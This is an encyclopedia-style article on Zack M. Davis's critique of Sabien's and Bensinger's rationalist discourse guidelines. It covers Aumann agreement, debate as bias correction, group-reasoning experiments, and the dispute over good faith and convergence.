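# Zack M. Davis's "'Rationalist Discourse' Is Like 'Physicist Motors'" and the dispute over rules for truth-seeking argument

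## The two lists of guidelines and the theory behind the dispute

*"Rationalist Discourse" Is Like "Physicist Motors"* (2023) is an essay by Zack M. Davis about rules for arguing to find out what is true. It appeared on LessWrong, a forum where people who often call themselves rationalists study how to reason better. The forum grew out of blog posts that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in the late 2000s on probability, bias and changing one's mind. Davis holds that rationality consists of the laws of probability and decision theory, so a list of discourse guidelines (rules of thumb for how to argue) cannot be its "basics". Two LessWrong writers, Duncan Sabien and Rob Bensinger, had each just published such a list.

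Sabien published *Basics of Rationalist Discourse* (Sabien 2023) on 27 January 2023. On 1 February, Davis disputed one item on the list, the Fifth Guideline, in *Aiming for Convergence Is Like Discouraging Betting* (Davis 2023). Sabien objected that Davis had attacked a strawman, a weaker or more extreme version of the real position, and Davis responded on 3 February with *Reply to Duncan Sabien on Strawmanning* (Davis 2023). On 12 February, Bensinger posted his own list, *Elements of Rationalist Discourse* (Bensinger 2023), as a companion to Sabien's. Davis published the "Physicist Motors" essay on 26 February. He mentions both lists there but mainly examines Bensinger's, and the only item he singles out for criticism is Bensinger's ninth, Goodwill. The dispute resumed in May 2025, when Sabien criticised Davis's approach to discussion in "Truth or Dare". Davis replied in January 2026 with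 *Disagreement Comes From the Dark World* (Davis 2026).

### Sabien's guidelines

Sabien numbers his guidelines from zero, so there are eleven. In paraphrase:

0. Expect good discussion to take effort.
1. Do not say things that are plainly false.
2. Keep what you observed apart from what you inferred, and let others see which is which.
3. Work out roughly how confident you are, and make that clear.
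4. Make claims clear and testable, or admit that they are not.
5. Aim for convergence on truth, and act as if the others are doing the same.
6. Keep at least two explanations in mind that fit the available information.
7. When restating someone's view, separate what they said from what you think it implies.
8. Let people reword or withdraw what they said.
9. Do not exploit ambiguous words or loaded categories.
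10. Take the greatest care of all when making claims about what goes on in another person's mind.

Sabien warns that these one-line versions are reminders for people who already understand the ideas, and that a newcomer who reads only the short list will probably misread it. Each guideline therefore comes with a long explanation, sample rewordings, a description of how a person may feel when about to break it, and some ways of asking someone else to follow it. For the second guideline, Sabien rewords "Keto works" as an account of what the speaker ate and for how long, how they checked that they were in ketosis, and the eight pounds they lost.

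Sabien uses "guideline" to mean a default. He compares the list to a set of priors, the probabilities a person holds before looking at the case at hand. Most marbles in the bag are red, but the next one may still be green, and breaking a guideline may likewise be the right thing to do. Whoever breaks one bears the burden of proof, and should have a specific reason and be willing to discuss it if asked. Sabien also wants people to welcome requests based on the guidelines, so that a speaker takes a question like "how sure are you?" as friendly. He predicts that an average member of the public who practised the guidelines for a month would think and communicate more clearly, but he does not promise that following them perfectly would make a discussion good. He also holds that someone who lacks the energy to meet the standards on a given occasion should lean towards saying nothing.

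How Sabien compiled the list matters for what Davis later says about it. Sabien tried for more than a year to derive good norms from first principles, and gave up. He then named about a dozen people whom he considered unusually good communicators, including Yudkowsky, the writer Julia Galef and Bensinger, and wrote down what was distinctive about how they talked. He estimates, without having counted, that these people follow the guidelines 10 to 1,000 times as often as the general public and 2 to 10 times as often as the median LessWrong user. The list therefore turns a description of people he admires into advice. His method cannot distinguish habits that make conclusions more accurate from habits that are only common among those people. Sabien draws a similar distinction when he writes that the tenth guideline is the least about sound reasoning and the most about social dynamics.

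The post received many upvotes, but readers did not agree on its contents. One LessWrong reviewer wanted something like it displayed prominently on the site, but could imagine replacing almost any guideline except the zeroth and the first, and was uncomfortable with the fifth.

### Bensinger's elements

Bensinger liked Sabien's list, but it did not match what he thought of as the basics. He wrote that his own list probably "won't match 'the basics' as other people perceive them", and he made it partly to find out how much his view differed from theirs. He gave most of the ten elements names, such as "Purpose-Minding", rather than phrasing them as commands, because he wanted readers to consider whether the ideas made sense before obeying them.

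The first element, Truth-Seeking, means trying to build a setting that favours accurate beliefs. It excludes "symmetric weapons", which are ways of winning an argument that work equally well whether the user is right or wrong. Non-Violence means not answering an argument with threats, coercion or the exposure of private information. Non-Deception means not steering people towards falser beliefs, and its corollary, Meta-Honesty, means making it easy for others to tell how literal and candid one is being. Localizability means that people can assess one step of an argument without taking a side on the whole. In a longer version of *Elements* for the Effective Altruism Forum, Bensinger explains why this is useful. When two factions form, members who criticise weak evidence on their own side look disloyal, so the evidence goes unchecked and both sides grow more extreme.

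Alternative-Minding means asking what evidence one has against rival hypotheses. It includes trying to pass an Ideological Turing Test by stating an opponent's view well enough that the opponent accepts it as their own. Reality-Minding is the habit of going and checking, and of rewarding people who bet or make predictions. Reducibility covers plain, concrete language and rough numbers for one's uncertainty. Purpose-Minding means keeping track of why one is having the conversation and concentrating on "cruxes", the beliefs that would change one's mind about the question if they turned out to be wrong.

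The next element, Goodwill, is to reward good reasoning in others more than most people do, and to prefer forgiveness to punishment and civility to incivility, except in places set aside for rougher argument. Bensinger adds in a footnote that this does not require assuming everyone is honest or well-meaning. The last element, Experience-Owning, is to present impressions and wishes as one's own, not as facts about the world.

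The two lists overlap substantially. Both include stating one's confidence, flagging inferences, and separating a person's words from one's reading of them. They are also supported in similar ways. Bensinger writes that much of his argument for the norms is "hard-won experience" that they work better than the alternatives, though he offers to defend any of them explicitly if asked.

### Evidence and ideal reasoners

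Davis wants a different kind of support and takes it from the theory of ideal reasoning. That theory starts from a definition of evidence, which Davis describes as the systematic correlation between the possible states of one's observations and the possible states of reality. An observation E is evidence about a hypothesis H when P(E | H), the probability of seeing E if H is true, differs from P(E | not H). By Bayes' theorem, the odds on H after seeing E are the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio P(E | H) / P(E | not H), so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

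Davis illustrates the point in *Aiming for Convergence* with a weather forecast. He can't learn whether it will rain on Saturday from tarot cards, because shuffling and dealing work the same way whether or not it is going to rain. He can learn something from his friend Maddie, who follows satellite cloud data, because her forecast depends on the clouds and the clouds differ between the two cases, not because she is friendly. In a comment under the same post, Davis extends this to everything people say, arguing that learning from a person's words is not fundamentally different from learning from a photograph. LessWrong's summary page *Aumann Agreement* contains the same comparison.

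If other people's beliefs are evidence, then two ideal reasoners who hear each other out should end up agreeing. The economist Robert Aumann made this idea precise in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), using Bayesian reasoners, who hold probabilities and update them on evidence by Bayes' theorem. He proved that if two Bayesian reasoners start from the same prior, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal, however much their information differs. Common knowledge is a strong condition. It requires that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

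The proof starts with the smallest set of possible situations that is common knowledge between the two, meaning that both know the truth lies in it, both know that both know, and so on. The first person's private information divides that set into pieces. Since his probability for the event is common knowledge, it must be the same in every piece, so it is also the probability of the event across the whole set. The same is true of the second person's probability. Because the two share a prior, the event has only one probability across the whole set, so their probabilities are equal.

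Aumann gives the example of two people with a coin of unknown bias, who both start by treating every degree of bias as equally likely. Each privately tosses it once. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If each has made several tosses and neither knows how many the other made, a report of 2/3 is harder to interpret, since it could come from one toss or from four. They may then need several rounds of reports before they agree.

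### Why ideal disagreement is unpredictable

Aumann's theorem applies at the end of a conversation, when the participants' estimates are common knowledge. *Disagreement is unpredictable* (Hanson 2002) covers the conversation before that point. It proves that a reasoner cannot tell another person with the same prior whether that person's later estimate will be higher or lower than the reasoner's current one. In Davis's example, once Bob has told Carol his belief, he should expect the difference between his belief and her new one to be zero on average.

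In a simple example, Bob and Carol each start with a probability of 1/2 that some claim is true. Each receives one private signal that is right 80% of the time, and the two signals err independently. Bob's signal points to "true", which raises his probability to 0.80, and he tells Carol. With probability 0.68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), her signal points the same way. The two signals together make the odds 16 to 1, so her probability rises to about 0.94. With probability 0.32, her signal points the other way, the two cancel out, and her probability stays at 0.50. Her average probability is 0.68 × 0.94 + 0.32 × 0.50, or 0.80, the same as Bob's.

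Bob's report closes the expected gap between his number and Carol's. Before he speaks, Carol is at either 0.80 or 0.20, and he expects her to be at about 0.61 on average, well below his own number. After he speaks, he can still bet at better than even odds that she will end up more confident than he is. But she would then be only slightly above him, and the smaller chance that she ends up far below him balances this.

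Human argument, by contrast, is predictable. A person who has just heard an opponent's case can usually predict correctly which side the opponent will be on after the reply. Davis takes this predictability as a sign that something other than the pursuit of truth is at work. Quick agreement of the ideal kind does occur in ordinary life. His *Disagreement Comes From the Dark World* describes someone at a bus stop who knows only that a bus comes every half-hour. A companion says that, according to the timetable, the next one is due in six minutes, and the person adopts that belief at once. *Aumann-agreement is common*, another LessWrong essay, adds that people tend to forget such cases. The disagreements that last are those in which each side suspects the other of bias, so they give a skewed picture of disagreement in general.

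One limit of the mathematics affects Davis's wording. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states of the world, numbered 1 to 4, and a claim that is true in states 1 and 4. Bob can tell only whether the state is one of the first two or one of the last two. Carol can tell only whether it is state 4. If the state is 1, Bob's probability for the claim is 1/2 and Carol's is 1/3. Each knows the other's probability, yet they differ, because Carol cannot be sure that Bob knows hers. Carol learns nothing when Bob announces 1/2, since he would announce it in any of the four states. He can therefore report his belief honestly and still foresee that her probability will be lower than his. The expected gap is zero given what Bob has reported, but it need not be zero given the evidence he keeps back. Hanson rules out a gap that persists after Bob openly predicts it. If Bob told Carol that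 he expected her probability to be lower, she would infer that the state was 1 or 2 and move to 1/2 herself.

Both theorems also need a common prior, and it is far from obvious that reasonable people must share one. Aumann noticed that his result might count against the assumption, because people who respect each other's opinions do disagree strongly. He did not think this settled the matter, since such people may suspect each other of systematic errors in weighing evidence. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon priors require origin disputes*, defended the assumption by arguing that Bayesians who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same priors.

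Even when eventual agreement is guaranteed, it may not be quick. According to Hanson, the known ways of reaching it can take an enormous amount of information or number of announcements, and they can fail if people keep learning new things in private. One commenter on Davis's 2026 essay objected for this reason that Aumann had described an end state, which does not show that seeking consensus is an efficient procedure. Davis does not assume that anyone meets the ideal conditions, and he writes in the "Physicist Motors" essay that nobody can build an ideal Bayesian reasoner. He uses the theory the way a physicist uses the ideal engine to explain why a real engine wastes energy.

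## Why Davis says guidelines cannot be the basics of rationality

Davis bases his case against the two lists on a comparison with engines. In the "Physicist Motors" essay, he imagines a physics student who finds a blog post offering guidelines for "physicist motors", which supposedly differ from ordinary motors because they draw on physicists' knowledge. Most of the advice might be sensible, but the student would find the label odd. Physics describes how energy can become work, and every motor obeys its laws, whoever designed it, so the label does not pick out a distinct kind of motor. Physicists can describe an ideal, such as the Carnot engine, which gets as much work as possible out of heat flowing between two temperatures, but nobody can build one. Real electric motors, diesel engines and jet engines each require their own practical knowledge, and an engineer who is good with one may be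 the wrong person to work on another.

Davis then applies the same argument to discussion. Probability and decision theory describe how information can become "optimization power", the ability to bring about the results one wants. Any discussion that achieves something does so within those laws, whether in a courtroom or at a bus stop. Ideal Bayesian reasoners exchanging probabilities correspond to the Carnot engine. Real groups have to use imperfect procedures, which Davis calls discourse algorithms, and the best one depends on the task and the participants. He therefore expects no single style of "rationalist discourse".

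Davis thinks Sabien and Bensinger use the name "basics" for the wrong kind of thing. He reserves it for the principles that someone would use to explain why a guideline is a good idea. These include the definition of evidence, the need for evidence even to single out the right hypothesis from all the possible ones, and the principle that an argument can improve a conclusion only if it could change that conclusion. Someone who would reach the same conclusion whatever arguments they found doesn't make it more accurate by listing the arguments that support it.

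A commenter on the essay offered a parallel from statistics, where introductory courses teach recipes for when a researcher may draw a conclusion. The commenter had instead learned the theory, which covers the properties of different procedures, such as how large an effect they will estimate when there is none. A student who knows those properties can choose a procedure for a case the recipes do not cover.

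Davis makes the same argument about martial arts. Boxing, karate and ju-jitsu suit different kinds of fight, and a master of any of them would easily beat a novice in another. Physics and anatomy can explain why a particular school fails to teach its students to fight. But if a karate master advertised lessons in the "elements" of "martialist" fighting, people might wonder how much fighting the master had done. Either all fighting is "martialist", or people can win fights without being "martialist". Kicking is essential to many martial arts but has no place in boxing, so a technique can be essential to one good system and absent from another.

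Yudkowsky complained that many of his readers had missed the deep principles and picked up only a vague spirit of how to reason and argue. Davis thinks both lists codify this spirit. Neither author marks which guidelines follow from the laws of rationality and which come from taste, politeness or local circumstances, so a reader cannot tell which to keep when circumstances change.

### Debate as a way of correcting bias

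Davis's main example of a discourse algorithm is debate, along with the related adversarial trial. One group searches for arguments for a claim, another searches for arguments against it, and an audience considers both. In a trial, a judge or jury also announces a verdict, which the court adds to its shared map, the beliefs it treats as established.

Davis explains the success of debate by a fault in individual reasoning. Once people have reached a conclusion, they tend to rationalise, searching mainly for more arguments in its favour. Further thought then makes them more certain even when strong counterarguments exist, because they never look for them. In a debate, someone with the opposite bias looks for those counterarguments. Neither debater has to be fair, as long as the audience hears both and can tell a good argument from a bad one.

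Davis also sees serious flaws in debate. Debaters rarely change their minds, so most of the benefit goes to undecided onlookers. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (Handfield, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) models one possible reason. In the model, everyone gains if the group agrees on the truth, but each person loses something by changing their own mind. Each debater therefore has an incentive to leave the effort of exploring other views to somebody else.

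Much of the reasoning may also happen before a debate begins. Suppose one person in a city of a million committed a crime. Raising the probability that a particular resident did it from one in a million to 50% takes enough evidence to double the odds about 20 times. Going from 50% to 99% takes only about seven more doublings. If the police do the first part and the court does the second, choosing whom to put on trial settles most of the question.

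Finally, each side has a reason to hide what it knows. If the defence in a trial finds evidence that would help the prosecution, it gains nothing by reporting that evidence, and the prosecution may never find it. Davis returned to this problem in a discussion with Said Achmiz, a frequent LessWrong commenter, which he published in November 2025. In his toy example, reality is either A or B, with even odds, and generates 20 cards. Each card is twice as likely to name the true state as the false one. Davis has seen three cards, all marked A, so his odds are 8 to 1 in favour of A. An opponent who believes B then shows him four cards marked B. If the opponent simply happened to find those four, the odds become 8 to 16, or 1 to 2. But if the opponent has seen all 20 cards and shown him every B, the other 16 must say A, and the odds become 2^16 to 2^4, or 4,096 to 1 in favour of A. Real opponents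 fall between these two cases, so the listener has to estimate how selective they are being.

Achmiz thought this was bad advice, because people who try to guess how an opponent has filtered the evidence get fooled. He also thought that arguments differ from cards because nobody can check all the implications of an argument on the spot, so a debater who cannot answer one may be right to keep their position until they have had time to think. Davis agreed that nothing works better for human beings than debate, but he held that, outside formal roles such as a lawyer's, people should admit at once when an opponent has made a good point. They can do this whether or not the opponent does the same, and anyone who keeps track will take their remaining objections more seriously.

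Davis's main worry about the lists comes from this account of debate. When people treat a discussion as a joint project, nobody has the job of finding the errors. He thinks they could end up doing worse than ordinary debaters, particularly if they do not understand why debate works. *Adversariality and Ideal Argumentation*, a philosophy paper, illustrates the value of an opponent with Sonia and Charles, who each want to win an argument about which party has the best platform. Because they fear losing face, they spend an hour looking for weaknesses in each other's case, until Charles runs out of replies and gives up his belief that the Conservatives have the best platform.

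### Experiments on arguing in groups

The psychologist Hugo Mercier and the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber hold a view close to Davis's, that the main function of reasoning is to argue with others. In an interview with ProSocial World (2018), they described people as biased and lazy when producing reasons, but much more objective and demanding when evaluating other people's. Mercier concludes in a review of the evidence that more debate and conflict between opinions lead to better outcomes, because people then spend more of their effort on evaluation.

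Trouche, Sander and Mercier, in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), gave 98 Swiss students a logic puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people answer that they cannot tell without knowing whether Linda is married, but the answer is yes. If she is married, she is looking at the unmarried Patrick, and if she is not, the married Paul is looking at her.

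The students answered alone and then discussed the puzzle in groups of three to five until they agreed. The researchers analysed 87 students in 22 groups, and counted an answer as correct only if it came with a sound reason. The share of correct answers rose from 22% before discussion to 63% after. In 11 groups at least one member had solved the puzzle alone, and all 11 adopted the right answer. In five of them, a single person had to persuade companions who all shared the same wrong answer. The researchers left out one group that had heard the right answer but rejected it because its members thought some people, such as widowers, may be neither married nor unmarried. Afterwards, 39% of the students solved two new puzzles alone, including one for which "cannot be determined" was correct, so some of them had learned the reasoning.

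In another experiment, Trouche and colleagues showed people one written argument against their answer to the same puzzle. Of the 166 who had given the usual wrong answer, 65 changed their minds, while none of the 19 who had answered correctly did. People will apparently abandon a position readily when they don't have to defend a side in public.

These results support Davis's claim that people can correct one another's mistakes, but they also count against his worry. The student groups were told to reach a consensus and nobody was assigned to oppose the others, yet the members' different starting answers led to enough criticism. However, a logic puzzle has an answer anyone can check, and nobody benefits from getting it wrong.

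In *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types* (2025), Massolo and Traversi tested reasoning about abortion, a subject on which people do take sides. They asked 111 Argentine psychology students to judge whether eight arguments were logically valid, first alone and then in groups. Average accuracy rose from 67% to 77%. Students became better at spotting invalid arguments for conclusions they agreed with (62% to 75%), as Davis would expect, but worse at spotting invalid arguments for conclusions they opposed (77% to 65%). A lone member with the right answer also seemed to matter less than in the marriage puzzle. A model in which a group adopts whatever two-thirds of its members already think fitted 48% of the groups' correct answers, while one in which a single correct member is enough fitted 21%. About two-thirds of the groups contained nobody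 who opposed abortion, so the absence of the critic Davis describes may have been part of the problem.

Felton, Crowell and Liu (2015), in *Arguing to Agree*, compared the two styles of argument more directly. Some participants argued about capital punishment to persuade their partner, and others to reach a consensus. All then wrote essays defending their own opinions. Those who had sought consensus were more likely to mention claims that challenged their position and to use points their partner had raised. Felton and Crowell (2022), in *Argumentation as a Collaborative Enterprise*, cite other studies of adolescents and young adults in which consensus-seeking led to better learning. This is evidence that collaboration can reduce one-sidedness, although a balanced essay may still reach a false conclusion. A test of Davis's worry would have to compare groups that followed Sabien's or Bensinger's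 guidelines with groups that had an appointed critic, and none of these experiments did so.

### The Goodwill element

Davis checks each item on Bensinger's list by asking what goes wrong if people ignore it. The first eight pass. Non-Violence passes because threats work just as well for people who are wrong, so winning by threats is no evidence for a claim. Alternative-Minding passes because people who never ask how they know they are not in some other possible world will be wrong if they are in one. Localizability passes because someone can accept that A implies B while denying A.

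Davis cannot find a similar justification for the ninth item, Goodwill, in which Bensinger recommends erring "on the side of carrots over sticks". He sees no clear reason why a group that punishes bad reasoning more than most people do would reach more false conclusions. He accepts that goodwill may be necessary in many good discourse algorithms, but he compares putting it on a general list to advising motor designers to use more pistons than most engineers do. Pistons turn the force of expanding gas into rotation, and a designer who knows this can work out whether a particular motor needs them.

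He also objects to Bensinger's use of "updating", or changing one's mind in response to evidence, as an example of conduct to reward. In person, Davis tends to agree with people he likes before working through their arguments, and the agreement fades after the conversation. Rewarding him for this would make the habit worse.

One commenter replied that Goodwill has a straightforward justification, because without it most people take disagreement as a personal attack, then use arguments as weapons and stop exchanging evidence. The commenter held that a norm that counters a common bias is as much a part of rationality as one that comes directly from probability theory. This answers Davis's question by describing how a lack of goodwill could lead to false conclusions. But the commenter also thought goodwill matters more on Twitter than on LessWrong, where fewer people react to disagreement with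 hostility. That fits Davis's view that the right procedure depends on the participants.

In the comments, Davis offered another possible justification, which is that erring in one direction can do more harm than erring in the other. A worker who arrives ten minutes late gets into trouble, while one who arrives ten minutes early reads a magazine, so it makes sense to leave home early. Similarly, a comment that is too harsh may start a flame war, while one that is too mild loses only a little clarity. Davis conceded that he would have written about Goodwill differently, and might not have written the essay at all, if Bensinger had given this reasoning, though he would still have been sceptical. In a group whose members already hesitate to criticise one another, being too mild could do more harm than being too harsh, because errors would go unchallenged.

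Bensinger welcomed the criticism and agreed that Goodwill looked a little odd on the list. He suspected that something like it plays an important part in most human discussion that reliably reaches the truth, but he did not know why. He wrote that if he understood it better, he might be able to reduce it to simpler and more universal rules, which is close to what Davis was asking for.

### Objections to the analogy

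Several readers thought motors were a poor comparison. One pointed out that anything called a motor obeys physics and produces motion, while plenty of discussion does not lead people towards the truth. "Rationalist discourse" could therefore name a real subset of discourse, which is a fair criticism of Davis's claim about the label. However, that subset would contain whatever leads to true beliefs, and the same reader allowed that it might include styles very different from the ones on the two lists.

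Another commenter argued that "physicist motors" once existed. People long built windmills and water wheels by intuition, until engineers in the 18th and 19th centuries applied mathematics and physics and made them far more efficient. The phrase sounds strange now only because that approach won. This history shows that theory-based design can be a distinct approach, contrary to what Davis suggests, but it also supports his advice to teach the theory. The commenter added that customers could see which motor designs were better because performance is easy to measure, but the quality of a discussion is much harder to judge. A designer of electric motors replied that motors involve difficult choices too. Stronger magnets might give 30% more torque but increase the energy lost in the copper by 50%, and it is often unclear from the customer's specification which matters more.

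A LessWrong moderator objected that Davis had switched between two meanings of "rationalist". The motors comparison works if a rationalist is someone who studies the laws of rationality, but Sabien and Bensinger seemed to mean someone who is training to think well. Davis agreed that the comparison depends on the first meaning, but thought many of his other points did not. He added that Yudkowsky's great contribution was to explain that there are objective laws of thought, and he was bothered to see people use the name "rationalist" to promote norms without showing how they follow from those laws.

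In December 2024, a reviewer in LessWrong's annual assessment of older posts rejected the comparison but thought the criticism of Goodwill was "pretty good". The reviewer could easily imagine a book called "Physicist Motors" on the same shelf as "Motors for Hobbyist Boat Builders". The physicists' book would cover experiments and the mathematics of ideal motors, while the boat builders' book would give rules of thumb. A guide to rationalist discourse could likewise be more closely connected to truth-seeking than a guide to friendly conversation. But the example does little to defend the two lists, because they consist mostly of rules of thumb.

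Sabien rejected the whole essay as a strawman. In his view, its title and central thesis implied that both lists rested on ungrounded theory, when he and Bensinger had built them by studying what works in practice. Achmiz answered that Davis had implied no such thing and, if anything, had treated the lists as lacking a theory. He added that someone could make the same claim for the opposite advice, such as adopting an adversarial attitude, and readers would have no way to choose between the two.

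Achmiz is right about the essay, since Davis complains that the authors did not derive their guidelines from principles. But observation can give a rule good support before anyone has a theory of it. People built useful water wheels by trial and error because they could see how much grain each one ground. Sabien had no comparable measure of how well his guidelines worked. Researchers could get one by having some groups follow his guidelines and others the opposite advice, then comparing how often each reached the right answer.

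## Whether truth-seeking is a form of cooperation

In the Fifth Guideline, Sabien asks people to aim for convergence on truth and to act as if the others in the conversation are doing the same. He acknowledges in *Basics of Rationalist Discourse* that even on LessWrong, many people often put other goals first. But he believes misunderstandings and brief lapses of temper are far more common than bad faith, so anyone who quickly responds to bad behaviour in kind will often make things worse and look to the other person like the one who started the fight. He recommends giving people one or two more chances than usual, since those acting in bad faith will usually prove it soon.

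He offers no figures, but Bayes' theorem shows how the advice could be right. Suppose one person in 20 argues in bad faith, and that these people sound hostile in 80% of their remarks, while everyone else sounds hostile in 20%. One hostile remark then raises the probability of bad faith from 5% to only 17%, so someone who retaliated at once would be wrong about five times in six. After a second hostile remark the probability is 46%, and after a third it is 77%. If half of all people argued in bad faith, a single hostile remark would raise the probability to 80%. The value of the extra chances therefore depends on how common bad faith is, and Sabien and Davis disagree about that.

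### Disagreement in a prediction market

Davis objects first to the word "convergence". He compares argument to a prediction market, where people trade shares that pay $1 if some event happens. In his example from *Aiming for Convergence Is Like Discouraging Betting*, the market puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 85%, so a "No" share, which pays $1 if it stays dry, costs 15 cents. A trader called Kimber thinks the chance of rain is 80%, which makes a "No" share worth 20 cents to her, so she buys at 15 cents for an expected gain of 5 cents. With enough money, she would keep buying until the market stood at 80%. If she is right, her disagreement makes the market more accurate, though her aim was to make money from the other traders and not to agree with them.

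Davis thinks good discussions work in much the same way. In his example, a commenter in a forum thread on the causes of the Industrial Revolution points out that cities closer to coalfields started growing faster in 1750. She does so because nobody else has, and because she hopes to win the esteem of other history enthusiasts. Davis finds it almost contradictory to tell her to act as if the others are already aiming for convergence on truth, since if she believed that, she would have nothing to correct. Sabien objected that people may disagree only because they have seen different evidence. Davis answered that he meant disagreements that persist after people have had time to compare what they know.

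The LessWrong user gjm defended Sabien in April 2023, in *On "aiming for convergence on truth"* (gjm 2023). A person in an argument may want to win, to learn, to teach, or simply to end up agreeing. gjm thinks Sabien wants people to learn and teach, and expects agreement to follow because there is only one truth to find. Sabien wrote that gjm had passed his Ideological Turing Test "with at least a B+".

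The market example also supports Sabien more than Davis had noticed. When Kimber buys, the price moves towards her estimate, so she and the market converge. If the price hardly moves, she should suspect that the other traders know something she does not, and move her estimate towards theirs. gjm pointed out that Davis had used "diverge" to mean starting with a different view, whereas "converge" describes what happens next. Davis conceded that the passage was "bad writing and sloppy thinking on my part".

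One commenter still could not see what aiming for convergence adds to aiming for truth. If the truth is 100 on some scale, and new evidence moves one person from 1 to 2 and another from 3 to 10, both get closer to the truth but further from each other. In reply, gjm said that this seldom happens when people are talking to each other, and that the two aims can lead to different behaviour. Someone who disagrees with a friend about how much the climate will warm by 2100 could look up the official projections, which may improve their own estimate but not the friend's. Or they could both explain their reasons and examine each other's best arguments. Both methods aim at truth, but only the second pools what they know. "Convergence" is a poor name for pooling information, and Sabien later agreed that his wording had not expressed the idea well.

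Pooling information is also where the comparison with markets is weakest. A commenter called DirectedEvolution noted that prediction markets reward people for withholding information. Kimber profits only if she buys before others learn what she knows, so she has a reason to keep her weather data private until she has finished buying. Debate is better in this respect, because a debater who wants esteem has to reveal their evidence to get it. But as in a trial, this incentive covers only evidence for the debater's own side.

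### Whether argument is a Prisoner's Dilemma

Sabien describes arguments using "cooperation" and "defection", terms from the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. When the game repeats, a player can respond to defection by defecting, to get the other to cooperate in future.

Davis accepts this as a description of housework but not of honest inquiry. If his roommate refuses to do the dishes, he might refuse too, because washing up is a chore he does only for the sake of a clean kitchen. But a person who wants the right answer benefits from reasoning well even if the other person reasons badly, and would only hurt themselves by reasoning badly in return.

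For the same reason, Davis separates good faith from friendliness. He defines bad faith as appearing to act from one set of motives while acting from another, so an opponent who is open about their motives can argue in good faith. He imagines someone who, when asked whether they are treating the other person as a partner, answers that they aren't, because they think the other's arguments are bad and want to refute them in public, partly to gain status. Davis considers this a good-faith reply. Sabien thought it unkind but said it broke none of his guidelines, and Davis then wondered what the Fifth Guideline was meant to rule out. In a later explanation, Sabien compared LessWrong to a football team. Players should pass to their teammates until the teammates prove unreliable, and nobody should join the team and then refuse from the start to coordinate with it.

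However, status can bring the Prisoner's Dilemma back. In an example from gjm, two people argue about theoretical physics before an audience that cannot follow the mathematics. Each can do the calculation carefully and report the result, or give a vague but persuasive argument. If both calculate, they can check each other's work and will probably agree on the answer. If both are vague, nobody learns anything. If only one calculates, the audience sides with the one who was vague, who gets all the esteem.

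gjm was unsure whether this was really a Prisoner's Dilemma, because the person who calculates alone may still be better off for having learned something. The answer depends on what that person wants. Someone who cares most about the physics should calculate regardless of what the opponent does, as Davis argues, but someone who cares most about the audience has a reason to stop. Davis thinks people mostly do care about status. He told gjm that he would be lying if he claimed to comment only so that others would have more accurate beliefs.

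Davis's solution is to give status to people who teach others something true. He suggested that readers think slightly more of gjm for catching Davis's mistake and slightly less of Davis for making it. He worried that under Sabien's approach, people would treat finding an error in someone's calculation as defection because it feels unfriendly. But Davis's solution works only if the audience can tell who is right, and the audience in the physics example can't.

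In principle, a person can ignore an opponent's bid for status and answer the argument. According to gjm, people find this hard in practice, and those who assume that an opponent is hostile will almost certainly become hostile themselves. Davis compares learning from a person to learning from a photograph, and in a comment under *Aiming for Convergence* he remarked that it would be strange to give a photograph two more chances to show its good faith. Hostility is a problem for this comparison because a person who expects ridicule may stop offering evidence, while a photograph contains the same information however one treats it.

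### Arguing as if on the same side

In a footnote to the Goodwill element, Bensinger similarly suggests that people should normally argue as if they were "role-playing being on the same side" as those who disagree with them. In the "Physicist Motors" essay, Davis objects that this conflicts with Bensinger's own rule against deception, because people who are not on the same side would be pretending. He compares it to concern trolling, which means posing as a group's ally to undermine it.

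Davis argues that people dislike concern trolls because arguments are often a way to help one's faction. A faction benefits if society adds certain beliefs to its shared map, so members look for arguments for those beliefs whether or not the beliefs are true. A concern troll poses as a member while trying to keep those beliefs off the map, and the faction would rather face an open enemy than a double agent. Davis argues that rationalists can't escape this by forming a faction that wants only an accurate map, because they have other interests too, and anyone could claim to want only accuracy.

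Bensinger replied that he had not meant that people should pretend. His original footnote linked to a comment by another user, who distinguished being on the same side from acting warm or cheerful. If two people know they are on the same side, one can call the other's idea stupid without seeming to attack them. Bensinger wanted "to make typical disagreements feel less like battles between warring armies". He expected the advice to rest on simple facts about human brains rather than mathematics, and he thought people should keep challenging it until someone had argued for it more clearly. His answer works for people who share an aim, but "role-playing" still means pretending for those who do not, so Davis's objection to the wording stands.

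Davis answered that disagreements often feel like battles because they are conflicts in disguise. If he stole a loaf of bread and told a policeman that he didn't, the two would appear to hold different beliefs, but Davis would be lying to stay out of jail. He thinks most predictable disagreements have a similar cause, except that people usually also hide the motive from themselves. He fears that if such people try to be on the same side, each will accept the other's flattering falsehoods in return for acceptance of their own.

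In August 2023 he developed this view in *Assume Bad Faith* (Davis 2023), arguing that the motive behind a lasting disagreement need not be conscious. If someone says that a green apple is red, the listener is equally misled whether the speaker is lying or wearing rose-coloured glasses. The difference matters mainly because a strong enough argument will often persuade a biased person but won't stop a liar from lying.

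In Davis's main example, a factory owner wants to build on neighbouring wetlands and an environmental group wants to stop it. The regulator can protect birds but not wetlands, so the two sides argue about whether the factory's gas harms birds. Davis would let people point out both sides' motives. The parties could then bargain over the land without distorting what society believes about the gas. A commenter on *Assume Bad Faith* objected that the parties can't choose to do this, because the regulator will decide on the birds alone and whichever side concedes that point will lose. Another reader thought many disagreements are hidden conflicts but a fair number come from different priors, which Aumann's theorem doesn't cover.

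Despite the title, Davis advises most people to address arguments rather than motives. He would question motives only as a last resort, and would then name a specific motive instead of making a general accusation of bad faith. Sabien's advice is similar. He would replace "You're clearly here in bad faith" with a description of the remarks that made him suspicious and an offer to slow down or start again. But a reviewer of Davis's essay thought it missed the main purpose of assuming good faith, which is to stop spirals of distrust. People can do that without believing anything false, by remembering that they may have misread each other.

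### Self-fulfilling distrust

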